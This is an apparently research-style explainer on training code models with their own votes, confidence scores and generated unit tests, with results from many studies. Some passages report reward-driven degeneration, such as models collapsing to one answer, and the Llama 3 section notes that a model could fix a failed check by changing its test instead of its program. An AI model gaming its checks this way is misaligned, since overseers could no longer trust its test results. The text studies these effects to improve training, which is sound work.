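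The timing of collapse could help someone choose which model to train. He and colleagues define the *model collapse step* as the training step at which less than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match the true rewards. (In the terms used earlier, this is performance collapse.) Across seven models, a small sample, those that collapsed later under majority-vote training also gained more from ordinary training on true answers, and the step predicted these gains better than pass@k did. With settings chosen to speed up failure, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and testing all seven took less than a fifth of the tokens that full training would have. He and colleagues also say that the measure needs no true answers, but this seems to conflict with its definition, which compares majority-vote rewards with true rewards.

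### Votes and confidence for code

Majority voting is hard to apply to programs because two correct programs rarely have the same text. One could instead run the programs and vote on their outputs. In the longest-string example, the model wrote A 40% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. Given "zoo" and "apple", A and C both return "apple" and outvote the faulty B. But given "dog" and "cat", A and B return "dog" and outvote C, which is just as correct. This is the same error as in the bad tie test, even though no one wrote a test here.

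Confidence is easier to apply, since a model assigns probabilities to any text. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried four confidence rewards on 6,753 competitive programming problems. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had held up under majority vote in mathematics, and compared the results with those from GRPO using real tests.

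With the best confidence reward, the model reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems, after 30 steps. The model trained on tests reached 15.4% after 100 steps. But scores under all four confidence rewards then levelled off or declined, and the lowest was 9.3% by step 200. The models had stopped reasoning at length. Their responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to around 1,000 or fewer by step 100, compared with about 5,300 for the model trained on tests. Confidence rose for both correct and incorrect programs, so it became less useful for telling them apart.

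Jin and colleagues then asked whether confidence training could serve as a warm-up that needs no tests. They took models from several points in the runs and trained them on real tests for 40 more steps. With one reward, a model that had trained on confidence for 50 steps ended at 15.1%, about the same as one trained on tests from the start. After 105 steps of confidence training, it reached only 12.0%. With another reward, even the model from the late starting point recovered to 14.8%, so the damage isn't always lasting. But a warm-up that only matches ordinary training isn't worth much unless tests require a lot of resources.

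Training on a small set slowed the decline but didn't stop it. When the model trained on the 279 problems of LiveCodeBench itself, its output length collapsed around step 70, and pass@1 fell from 16% to 10% with one reward. These results are less reassuring than the small-set results in mathematics, though 279 problems is between the sizes that He and colleagues found safe and unsafe, and the reward was also different.

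### Why wrong votes can still teach the right thing

In an earlier experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of the majority vote itself from 66.4% to 85.2% on a set of 500 problems. Sharpening alone can't explain this gain. If training only made each leading answer more likely, a single attempt could at best become as accurate as the original vote, and the vote would not improve. The model must have learned something from some problems that helped it on others.

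Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue for judging wrong votes by their combined effect across the whole batch. A training step adds up the changes computed from each problem (its *gradient*) and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore hardly affects its own problem, but it matters if many wrong votes push the model in the same direction.

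To test this, they took five Qwen and Llama models and calculated two updates from the same attempts, one using majority votes and one using true answers. They compared directions with the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Even two true-answer updates differ if they come from different problems, with cosines between 0.37 and 0.84. So the researchers split the problems into two halves and calculated

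X / √(Y · Z)

where X is the cosine between the vote update on one half and the true update on the other, Y is the cosine between the two true updates, and Z the cosine between the two vote updates. This cancels the noise that comes from having a limited number of problems. The result was between 0.997 and 1.013 for all five models (sampling error can push it slightly above 1). In expectation, the votes and the true answers pointed the same way. The estimates for the two Llama models were less precise, and their margins of error reached down to 0.92 and 0.94.

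Any single batch still differs somewhat. Wilson and colleagues divide the difference into two parts:

vote update = (1 − b) × true update + E

Here b is the *shrinkage*, the share of the true update that is missing from the vote update. It shortens the step, much like a lower learning rate. E is the *misdirection*, the part of the vote update at right angles to the true one, and it changes the step's direction. For a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the vote and true updates were about 22 degrees apart at the start of training and 14 degrees apart after 20 steps, when shrinkage was 2%.

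Their Proposition 2 says when misdirection disappears. Let R be its size relative to the true update, B the number of problems in the batch, and ε the fraction of them with a wrong vote. Then

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of one problem's error and of its true gradient. The other two quantities matter more. ρ_e is how well the errors on different problems line up on average, and ρ_g is the same for the true gradients.

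If the errors share no common direction, ρ_e is zero and they add up like a random walk, so four times as many wrong votes make only twice as much total error. The true gradients do share a direction, so four times as many problems eventually give four times as much signal. In a large enough batch, the signal therefore exceeds the error, however many votes are wrong. But if the errors also share a direction, they grow as fast as the signal, and R never falls below ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g).

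Suppose 30% of the votes are wrong, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.02, which is close to what Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors are unrelated, R is 0.22 in a batch of 256 problems and 0.08 in a batch of 2,560. If the errors align as much as the true gradients do, R is 0.35 in the smaller batch and 0.31 in the larger one, and it never falls below 0.30, however large the batch. In the actual measurements, the errors of majority vote aligned no more than those of a random reward.

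In the clearest demonstration, the researchers corrupted true labels in two ways. In one version, they flipped labels at random. In the other, they flipped about as many by a shared rule, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The table gives the noise-corrected cosine similarity between each version's update and the true update for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

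| Labels flipped | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips weaken the update but don't change its direction. The shared rule favors short answers on every problem, and at 30% the update points slightly away from the true one. Confidence rewards also favor the same kind of answer on every problem. The confidence reward in this comparison scored 0.90, or 0.97 after a correction for length, but on two Llama models even the corrected version scored only 0.76 to 0.79.

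Rahman and colleagues replaced true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer to each problem. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced, but Llama models did noticeably worse once 50% were replaced.

### Where the match ends

These results are much more favorable to majority vote than the earlier collapses, but they concern single updates early in training. When Wilson and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model for 20 steps with each method, true answers still worked better than votes. On the 500-problem set, the accuracy of a single attempt rose by 24 percentage points with votes and 26 with true answers. The accuracy of a 64-attempt majority vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true answers. Training with votes therefore produced most of the single-attempt gain that true answers did, but only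 about a quarter of the majority-vote gain. This looks a lot like sharpening plus a modest amount of real learning.

Some learning carried over between problems. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in the set. After 20 steps of training on other problems, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance would produce.

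Small errors may also build up over a run. The errors of majority vote at consecutive steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward. This tendency to point in the same direction is weak, but over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues measured, the total error grew slightly faster than it would in a random walk. The comparison of directions also left out every problem on which all 16 attempts were right or all were wrong. If all are wrong, the vote can't be right, so the comparison left out some of the problems where majority vote does the most harm.

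The collapses fit this account fairly well. When a model answers 1 or 0 to everything, its errors almost all point in the same direction because each vote rewards the same habit. The errors presumably start out unrelated and become aligned once the model finds an answer that is rewarded on every problem. Nobody has measured that transition. The runs by Wilson and colleagues stopped after 20 steps, while the two collapses to a single answer took hundreds of steps.

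How easily errors spread from one question to another may depend on the kind of answer. Hwang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that all had the same ten answer letters. When 64 questions shared parameters, the model settled on the initially leading answer for 68% of them, compared with 83% when it trained on each question separately, because training on questions that had settled early kept shifting its answers to the others towards the same letters. Numerical answers to mathematics problems probably overlap much less.

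Fixed votes involve a similar trade-off. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced far less of the true update. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed votes prevented collapse with little loss of final accuracy. Fresh votes may therefore be better for short runs and fixed votes safer for long ones, though neither group tested this directly.

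For code, it matters whether a model's bugs are unrelated or follow a pattern, but none of these studies measured that. Some bugs clearly follow a pattern, such as forgetting about empty lists, and a model's attempts will often agree when they share such a bug. Wilson and colleagues expect true labels to help most with errors of this kind. A single test could catch the empty-list bug even if a larger batch of votes would keep rewarding it.

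## Turning test results into training data and rewards

Running a program gives information that the model did not supply. A model may be confident that `max(strings)` returns the longest string, but given "zoo" and "apple", Python returns "zoo", even though "apple" is longer. Unlike a confidence reward, a test makes r in the filter formula depend on what the program does and what the problem requires.

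Zhang, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus*, compared two ways to predict how many of a model's programs would pass. For each of nearly 20,000 competition problems, three code models wrote 15 programs apiece. The first predictor was the model's average uncertainty about the next token. For the second, the researchers ran the programs on test inputs, grouped those with identical outputs, and calculated how scattered the programs were across the groups. A good predictor would have a correlation with the pass rate close to −1. Token uncertainty had correlations of 0.08, −0.03 and −0.36 for the three models, and scatter had correlations of −0.33, −0.71 and −0.72.

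They did this without looking at the expected outputs, so they could only see whether programs agreed. When they fine-tuned each model on the programs whose outputs agreed most with the others, average pass@1 fell by 1.6 to 3.6 points. Dropping the problems with the most scattered outputs and training on preference pairs weighted by agreement gave gains of 1.1 to 2.8 points. Knowing the expected outputs makes most of this guesswork unnecessary.

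### How Llama 3 used execution feedback

Meta's researchers reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that their models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters improved significantly when trained on code data from a larger model. Training the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on its own unchecked data did not help and could make it worse.

The team then added execution feedback. The model wrote programming problems inspired by random code snippets, solved them, and wrote unit tests for its solutions. A parser and a linter (a tool that looks for likely mistakes without running the code) checked each solution, and the tests ran in an isolated container. If a solution failed any check, the team gave the model the error messages and had it try again. Only dialogues that passed every check went into the training data, about one million in all. They repeated this process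 over several rounds, using the improved model each time.

About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and passed after the model revised them, which isn't the same as a 20% gain in accuracy. The figure may also overstate how many programs the model fixed, because after a failed test the model could change either the program or the test. The researchers reported no comparison of scores with and without execution feedback, so their account is good evidence that a leading lab found unchecked data unhelpful, but not of how much the checks improved the model.

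The million dialogues were part of a set of 2.7 million synthetic coding examples. Another 1.2 million covered tasks such as explaining and documenting code, where running the program is less informative. For these, the model generated code from its own explanation, then assessed how well it matched the original.

### The procedure

One round usually goes like this:

1. Sample several programs for each problem from the current model, at a temperature high enough for them to differ.
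2. Run each program in isolation, with limits on time and memory.
3. Record the result of every test separately, including crashes and timeouts. If a test later turns out to be wrong, old programs can then get new scores without another run.
4. Select the programs to keep, or give each one a score.
5. Balance the data, so that a few easy problems or near-identical programs don't dominate.
6. Update the model.

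Meta's *Code Llama* (2023) used a simple method to turn test results into training data. A larger model wrote 62,000 interview-style questions. For each question, the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama wrote tests and ten solutions, and the first solution that passed went into the training data.

Small details in the training update can spoil a round even if the training data is well selected. Chaudhry at first did not train the model on the token that marks the end of an answer. The share of answers that hit the length limit rose to 36%, and Chaudhry had to restart all the tuning runs.

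### How much one round of filtering helps

Let c be the share of the model's programs that are correct, s the share of correct programs that pass the tests, and f the share of wrong programs that pass. Then

share of accepted programs that are correct = c·s / (c·s + (1 − c)·f)

Suppose 40% of programs are correct, 90% of the correct ones pass the tests, and 13% of the wrong ones pass. Out of 1,000 programs, the filter accepts 360 correct ones and 78 wrong ones, which raises the share of correct programs from 40% to about 82%.

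On a hard problem, only 5% of programs might be correct, and 20% of the wrong ones might pass. The filter would then accept 45 correct programs and 190 wrong ones, so only about 19% of the accepted programs would be correct.

These false positive rates are realistic. Lin and colleagues ran programs known to be wrong against test suites written by Llama 3.1 8B. The suites accepted 12.75% of them on MBPP and 20.76% on the harder LiveCodeBench.

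Equivalently, filtering multiplies the odds that a program is correct by s/f, which is about 7 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. The hard problem starts at odds of 1 to 19, so most programs that pass even a fairly good filter are still wrong. For 82% of the passing programs on that problem to be correct, the suite would have to accept only about 1% of wrong programs.

If f is larger than s, filtering makes the data worse. This happened with the bad test suite in the longest-string example, where s was two thirds and f was three quarters.

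The formula covers a single round, and later rounds can go differently if the same wrong programs pass every time.

### Small models over several rounds

*Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small models could keep improving by training on their own filtered solutions. In each round, the model wrote ten solutions to every training problem. The researchers kept at most one correct solution per problem and fine-tuned the model on those. They replaced the data every round, which is the setting where errors grow fastest if nothing checks the solutions.

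The experiments used two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each round used 2,000 solutions for GSM8K (school mathematics problems) or 1,000 for CodeContests (competitive programming problems). The table shows pass@1.

| Model and problems | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GSM8K | 41.9% | 52.5% | 56.0% | 56.9% | 57.6% |
| 9B, GSM8K | 66.4% | 81.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% | – |
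| 2B, CodeContests | 0.90% | 0.84% | 1.00% | 1.10% | 1.14% |
| 9B, CodeContests | 5.1% | 7.3% | 7.6% | 7.9% | – |

Performance never collapsed, and most of the gain in mathematics came in the first round. The 2B model's pass@20 on GSM8K rose from 76% to 83% in that round and then stayed there, so later rounds made the model more reliable without helping it solve more problems. After one round on unfiltered solutions, pass@1 was 45.1%, compared with 52.5% with filtering, and pass@20 fell to 71.6%.

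Some of the mathematics gain may come from formatting, because Costello and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its format also matched. This effect can be large. In a control run, Chaudhry rewarded the model for stating a clear final answer, right or wrong. Accuracy on sampled attempts rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, though it fell slightly when the model always chose its most likely next token.

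The results for code are much weaker. The test set had only 140 problems, so the 2B model's improvement amounts to a third of a problem per attempt, and the 9B model's to about four problems. For the 2B model, pass@1 was 0.85% after one round of unfiltered training, almost the same as the 0.84% with filtering. The study is decent evidence that filtered self-training can run for a few rounds without damage, but it gives little information about how much filtering helps with code.

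### Choosing the update

The main options are fine-tuning on passing programs, DPO and GRPO. In its original form, GRPO gives each attempt this score, called its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the attempt's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If one of eight attempts passes, it scores about +2.65 and each failure scores −0.38. If four pass, each success scores +1 and each failure scores −1. If seven pass, each success scores +0.38 and the one failure scores −2.65. An attempt therefore has more influence on the update when its result is rarer for that problem.

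When all eight pass or all eight fail, rᵢ equals μ for every attempt, so every advantage is zero. DPO can't use these groups either, because it needs pairs of a success and a failure. If all eight pass, fine-tuning would still train on them, though the model probably has little left to learn from them.

If each attempt passes with probability p, the chance that all eight attempts in a group pass or all eight fail is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is under 1% when p is 50%, but 43% when p is 90% and 66% when p is 5%. In Chaudhry's runs on mixed problems, the share of such groups rose from 26–29% in the first 25 steps to 61–70% in the last 25. In a debugging training run reported in *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026), all attempts passed in 51% of groups and all failed in 14%, so test results alone gave no signal in 65% of groups. A common remedy is to sample extra problems and drop these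 groups, which keeps each batch full of useful comparisons but uses more computing time.

Zhan and colleagues also compared the three updates directly. They trained Qwen models on 5,274 programs with single-line bugs and tested them on 1,205 others. They also asked the models to fix programs that were already correct and measured how often the models left them unchanged.

| Training | Pass rate, 4B model | Pass rate, 9B model | Lines edited, 4B | Correct programs unchanged, 4B |
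|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 41.2% | 15.3 | 30.6% |
| Fine-tuning on selected attempts | 41.2% | 47.9% | 10.2 | 34.9% |
| DPO | 51.5% | 56.6% | 8.7 | 30.6% |
| GRPO | 55.1% | 63.9% | 13.8 | 19.3% |

GRPO had the highest pass rates, but it also taught the model to rewrite code that wasn't broken, since a one-line fix and a complete rewrite earn the same reward if both pass the tests. Adding a reward for edits needed to fix the bug kept the 4B model's pass rate the same and shrank its edits to 3 lines, and the model left 48% of correct programs unchanged. The comparison with DPO is imperfect because the DPO pairs were ranked partly by edit quality, so DPO's smaller edits don't come from test results alone.

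Chaudhry compared fine-tuning and GRPO on counting puzzles in a more controlled way, using the same 100 problems, checker and number of attempts for both. Although fine-tuning also had 27 tuning runs and GRPO had none, GRPO scored 8.4 points higher on easy problems and 9.2 points higher on mixed ones. The fine-tuned model barely improved on the original when it always chose the most likely next token.

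However, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training only on correct attempts could compete with GRPO, whose main advantage came from dropping problems with no correct attempts. The results probably disagree because the methods took new samples at different rates. The competitive version of fine-tuning sampled from the latest model at every iteration, while Chaudhry's main version took all its samples from the original model. Fine-tuning with three rounds of sampling instead of one closed 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap. Chaudhry did not test more frequent sampling, so it is unknown how much more of the gap that would close.

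Fine-tuning suits a first attempt because it is easier to run and its data are easier to inspect. The evidence suggests that GRPO achieves a better final score, at least when the tests are good and there is enough computing power to run them at every step.

### Full marks or partial credit

On hard problems, every attempt may fail at least one test, in which case an all-or-nothing reward gives no training signal. One alternative is to reward the fraction of tests passed.

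But a program that passes more tests isn't necessarily closer to being correct. The repaired suite for the longest-string problem tests three inputs: `[]`, `["a", "bb", "ccc"]`, and `["zoo", "apple"]`. Program B passes two of the three tests, although sorting alphabetically is the wrong approach. `return max(strings, key=len)` also passes two, and it only needs a check for the empty list. Both programs get a reward of 0.67.

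Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, using 3,521 training problems, with 16 attempts at each of 64 problems per step. They also tried RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that compares each reward with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows results on 403 held-out problems.

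| Model and method | Pass@1, all-or-nothing | Pass@1, fraction | Pass@16, all-or-nothing | Pass@16, fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit and all-or-nothing rewards gave about the same pass@1 in three of the four comparisons. Pass@16 was about two points lower with partial credit in all four. That is a difference of only seven to nine problems, but its consistency makes chance a less likely explanation. Partial credit sped up early learning with GRPO, but the advantage faded. Using it for the first third of training and then switching to all-or-nothing rewards gave 40.6% and 57.8%, no real improvement over using all-or-nothing rewards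 throughout.

To find out why, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which none of the model's attempts passed every test. For each problem, they made one small update to the model using partial credit and checked whether it made a known correct program more likely. Overall, the updates barely raised the correct program's likelihood, because some attempts pushed the model towards it and others pushed the model away.

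One problem was to compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers. One attempt multiplied everything together and then divided, which produced enormous numbers. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another attempt was closer to the right method but had a bug and failed every test. Partial credit rewarded the first approach and penalized the second. In 57% of the 392 problems, an AI judge found that the update similarly favoured a program with an unhelpful approach and discouraged one that needed only a small fix.

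GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make partial credit even noisier. If four attempts score 0.50 and four score 0.51, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four had failed and four had succeeded. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) reports that this division can amplify small errors and that adding a rounding step made GRPO's correctness much more stable.

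Lin and colleagues saw a similar problem with DPO pairs. Requiring the preferred program to pass every test gave them 12,525 pairs, and the model trained on those pairs scored 40.8% on MBPP. Requiring it only to pass some tests and do better than the other program gave them 25,525 pairs, but the model then scored 36.0%, below its 38.6% before training. Requiring more than 75% of tests worked about as well as requiring all of them.

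The best argument for partial credit is that tests can be wrong. If one test in a suite of twenty is wrong, an all-or-nothing reward gives zero to every correct program that fails it, while rewarding the fraction of tests passed still gives those programs 0.95. Setting a high threshold for the fraction passed may therefore be reasonable when the tests are unreliable, but all-or-nothing seems the better default when they are reliable.

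### Too many easy problems

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at each of two problems, with a 90% success rate on one and 5% on the other. With perfect tests, the filter accepts about 18 programs for the easy problem and 1 for the hard one, with a 36% chance of accepting none for the hard one. Most of the training data then come from the problem the model can already solve reliably. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes the same bias in any method that gives every problem an equal number of attempts.

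In Chaudhry's mixed set, about a third of the problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 accepted attempts, or 7.5%. This may be one reason fine-tuning did so badly on hard test problems, where the fine-tuned models scored 23% to 30%, about the same as the original model's 29%. GRPO on the mixed set reached 58%. GRPO makes the same number of attempts at each problem it draws and gives a rare success a large advantage. Chaudhry suggests that limiting accepted attempts per problem might narrow the gap, but did not test this.

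A strict filter can also remove hard problems. Meta's researchers used earlier Llama 3 models to judge code for correctness and style, and at first kept only responses with perfect marks. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many difficult problems. The team then revised responses to the hardest problems until they passed the filter, which gave better results.

Besides limiting the number of programs per problem, researchers can make more attempts at hard problems. In *GenX*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) made 40 attempts at each introductory problem, 80 at each interview-level one and 160 at each competition problem. They also standardized the formatting before removing duplicates, so that programs differing only in spacing wouldn't count as separate solutions. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* goes further and keeps only one program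 from each group with matching syntax trees.

When the tests are weak, balancing raises the share of wrong programs in the training data, because false positives are most common among the accepted programs for hard problems. Suppose 90% of correct programs pass on each of the two problems above, and wrong programs pass 13% of the time on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. The share of accepted programs that are correct then falls from about 81% without balancing to 59% with equal numbers from each problem. Hard problems therefore need stricter tests before they get more weight.

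Keeping some human-written data in the training mix also helps. *Code Llama* drew 6% of its mix from its original code dataset and 2% from its natural-language dataset to keep the model from losing general skills. Human solutions can also cover problems that the model never solves. In Chaudhry's mixed set, 5 of the 100 problems had no correct answer in 192 attempts, so filtering left no solutions to train on for those problems.

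## Where the tests come from

A unit test needs an input and an expected output. Inputs are usually easy to invent, but finding the right output requires knowing the answer to the problem. That answer can come from a person, a trusted program, or the model being trained.

These sources differ in cost and in independence, meaning how unrelated their mistakes are to the model's own. If a person forgets to test the empty list, it does no harm as long as the model's programs handle empty lists correctly. But if the model doesn't account for empty lists, its programs will fail on them and its tests won't include them, so the tests won't catch the failure.

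| Source of the expected output | Main cost | Independence from the model | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Skilled work on every problem | High | Too few tests, missed edge cases |
| A trusted solution | One correct program per problem, then computing time | High for outputs, lower if a model picks the inputs | Invalid inputs, one answer required where several are right |
| The model being trained | Computing time | Low | Wrong outputs, trivial tests, misreadings shared with the code |

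### People

Even carefully curated benchmarks typically have only three to five tests per problem, as Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Code-A1*. Competition organisers write much better tests, with inputs designed to catch particular wrong ideas, including very large inputs that a slow program can't finish in time. But Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *CodeContests+* that platforms such as Codeforces and LeetCode keep these tests private. Anyone training a model on competition problems can therefore get the problems and many solutions, but usually has to make the tests.

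Experts also make mistakes. One problem at the 2007 world finals of the ACM ICPC, a university programming contest, had an incorrect test.

### Trusted solutions

If a problem has one known correct solution, running it on new inputs gives the expected outputs. A suite can then grow to hundreds of tests with little extra work, provided that the inputs are valid.

Automatically generated tests often have invalid inputs. CodeContests, a training set of 13,610 competition problems, got many of its tests by randomly altering existing inputs. Suppose a problem asks for an order in which to do some tasks, given that certain tasks must come before others. A random change can require two tasks to each come before the other, so no correct order exists. Wang and colleagues checked the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests and found that only 67.1% had valid inputs.

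They replaced the tests using AI agents. One agent reads the problem and writes a generator program, along with about 20 commands that make it produce small, large and deliberately awkward inputs. The agent writes a program because a language model can't write out an input as large as a graph with a million points. Another agent writes a validator, which checks each input against the rules in the problem and sends errors back for correction. The trusted solution is then run on the inputs to produce the expected outputs.

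The validator can be wrong too. If it is too strict, it will probably reject the sample inputs in the problem statement, which reveals the mistake. If it overlooks a rule, the samples pass anyway, so a few invalid tests get through.

Some problems also have several right answers. A test that accepts only the trusted solution's answer wrongly rejects the others, as the tie test in the longest-string suite does. For these problems, another agent writes a checker that decides whether an answer is acceptable instead of comparing it with a stored one.

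### Testing the tests

Programs already known to be right or wrong can reveal both kinds of error in a suite. In the longest-string example, program B showed that the suite needed another test, and program C showed that the tie test was bad.

Wang and colleagues did this on a large scale, using 1.72 million competition submissions that the official judges had marked right or wrong. For each of 10,166 problems, they measured the share of correct submissions that passed the suite (s in the filtering formula) and the share of wrong ones that failed it (1 − f). This took more than 300 million program runs on 25,000 processor cores.

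On more than 4,000 problems, the old CodeContests tests accepted at most 10% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. Checking those suites only against wrong programs would have made them look excellent. The new suites, with about 25 tests per problem instead of 101, scored well on both measures for over 80% more problems than the old ones. With 98 tests per problem, they did so for nearly twice as many.

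The team also released a smaller set of problems on which the new tests accept at least 90% of correct submissions and reject at least 90% of wrong ones. By the filtering formula, if 5% of a model's programs are correct and a suite exactly meets both thresholds, only 32% of the programs it accepts are correct.

To see whether better tests produce a better model, they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, once with the old tests and once with the new ones. They say both runs used the same problems. The table shows average pass@1 on LiveCodeBench over 15 attempts.

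| Difficulty | Old tests | New tests |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% |

The improvement is small considering how bad many of the old tests were. One likely reason is that a test suite that rejects every solution neither helps nor misleads the model, since the training method, a variant of GRPO, was designed to drop groups of solutions that all fail. With only one result per dataset, it is also hard to tell how much of the roughly one-point gain is due to chance.

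### Writing tests for known bugs

Wrong programs can also help in writing new tests. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, describe RobustTests, a system that does this for the CodeContests+ problems. A language model first writes many faulty solutions to each problem. The researchers keep only solutions that pass some of the existing tests and fail others, and only one for each pattern of passes and failures. They then show batches of these programs to the model and ask it for inputs that would expose the bugs.

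They then remove tests, old and new, according to these rules:

- Remove a test if a validator program finds that its input breaks the rules of the problem.
- Recompute the expected output with the trusted solution, and keep only tests whose outputs are correct.
- Remove a test if none of the faulty programs fails it.
- Group the remaining tests by which faulty programs they catch, and keep representatives from every group.

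This leaves about 200 tests per problem. They trained Qwen3-32B on roughly 3,300 problems of moderate difficulty and compared several versions of the test suite. In the last version, a program that passes only some tests receives a reward of up to 0.1, while one that passes all of them receives 1.1.

| Tests and reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ tests | 65.41 | 35.56 |
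| New tests without the grouping step | 66.82 | 36.23 |
| Grouping step without new tests | 66.91 | 36.41 |
| Both | 67.84 | 38.47 |
| Both, with partial credit | 68.39 | 38.50 |

The best competing suite scored 66.21 on LiveCodeBench. Tests that a language model wrote directly, without a generator program, scored 65.75, slightly higher than the CodeContests+ tests. This is another reason to give small differences little weight.

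The 1.5-point gain from grouping alone is odd, because under an all-or-nothing reward, removing a test can only make a suite more lenient, so removing duplicates shouldn't help. The selection may have removed some bad tests that rejected correct programs, or the difference may be partly luck. But adding new tests and selecting among them gave the best results on both benchmarks, which makes the overall improvement more believable.

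Another weakness of the method is that it assumes any program that passes all the existing tests is correct, and discards it. It therefore also discards the buggy programs that the old tests wrongly accept, though a new test may still catch such programs by accident. People's wrong submissions, with verdicts from official judges, don't have this problem and would be a better source of bugs where they are available.

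### Sol-Ver

Many problems have neither human tests nor a trusted solution. Lin and colleagues built Sol-Ver, short for solver-verifier, to train a model on tests it writes itself. The model they used, Llama 3.1 8B, also wrote 103,280 problems based on random pieces of open-source code.

For each problem, the model writes several programs and then a set of tests. It writes the test inputs first, covering ordinary cases, edge cases and difficult ones. It then predicts the output for each input several times, reasoning step by step, and the most common prediction becomes the test's expected output. This is a majority vote like the ones described earlier, but it is used only to set the expected outputs.

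The next step is to choose which tests to keep. Sol-Ver favours tests that maximize *branch coverage*, the share of a program's alternative paths that the tests run. Program A has one path for empty lists and another for non-empty lists, so a suite needs both to cover it fully. Sol-Ver also picks tests with varied outputs. If every expected output were True, a function that always returned True would pass.

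Coverage measures only how much of the model's code the tests run, so it can miss cases the code doesn't handle. If the model writes `return max(strings, key=len)` with no check for empty lists, the code has only one path, and a test with any non-empty list gives full coverage while leaving the empty list untested.

Sol-Ver then runs the programs on the tests. If at least one program passes every test, it treats both the program and the tests as correct. In the first round, this happened for only 45% of the examples. Sol-Ver fine-tunes the model on the accepted programs and tests to train it in both tasks. It then applies DPO to pairs of programs and pairs of tests. In each pair of tests, the preferred output comes from the accepted test, and the rejected output is a different prediction for the same input.

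Lin and colleagues repeated this for three rounds. In the third round, a program had to pass tests from both earlier versions of the model, but on the benchmarks, using both versions was hardly more accurate than using the second alone.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, code correct | 38.60% | 40.80% | 40.80% | 41.00% |
| MBPP, test outputs correct | 42.68% | 49.50% | 51.01% | 51.76% |
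| MBPP, wrong programs accepted | 12.75% | 10.32% | 10.06% | 9.60% |
| LiveCodeBench, code correct | 18.23% | 25.97% | 26.38% | 27.24% |
| LiveCodeBench, test outputs correct | 20.14% | 37.09% | 40.65% | 41.50% |
| LiveCodeBench, wrong programs accepted | 20.76% | 19.34% | 19.05% | 18.63% |

These raw scores are easier to interpret than the paper's percentages. The paper reports a 33.08% improvement in code on LiveCodeBench, but it divides the gain by the final score. Dividing by the starting score, as is usual, would give 49%. The headline 17.49% improvement in test generation is the average reduction in the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and does not measure the accuracy of the test outputs.

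The model improved at both tasks without human labels, and its scores had not fallen after three rounds, but most of the improvement came in the first. The code gain on MBPP was only 2.4 points. The gain on LiveCodeBench was much larger, but some of it may have come from learning what an answer should look like, since the starting model appears to have been the version without instruction training.

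Even at the end, nearly half of the test outputs on MBPP and most of those on LiveCodeBench were wrong. Such a weak tester can still produce useful training data because the data include only tests that agree with a program, and a wrong program and a wrong test usually give different answers.

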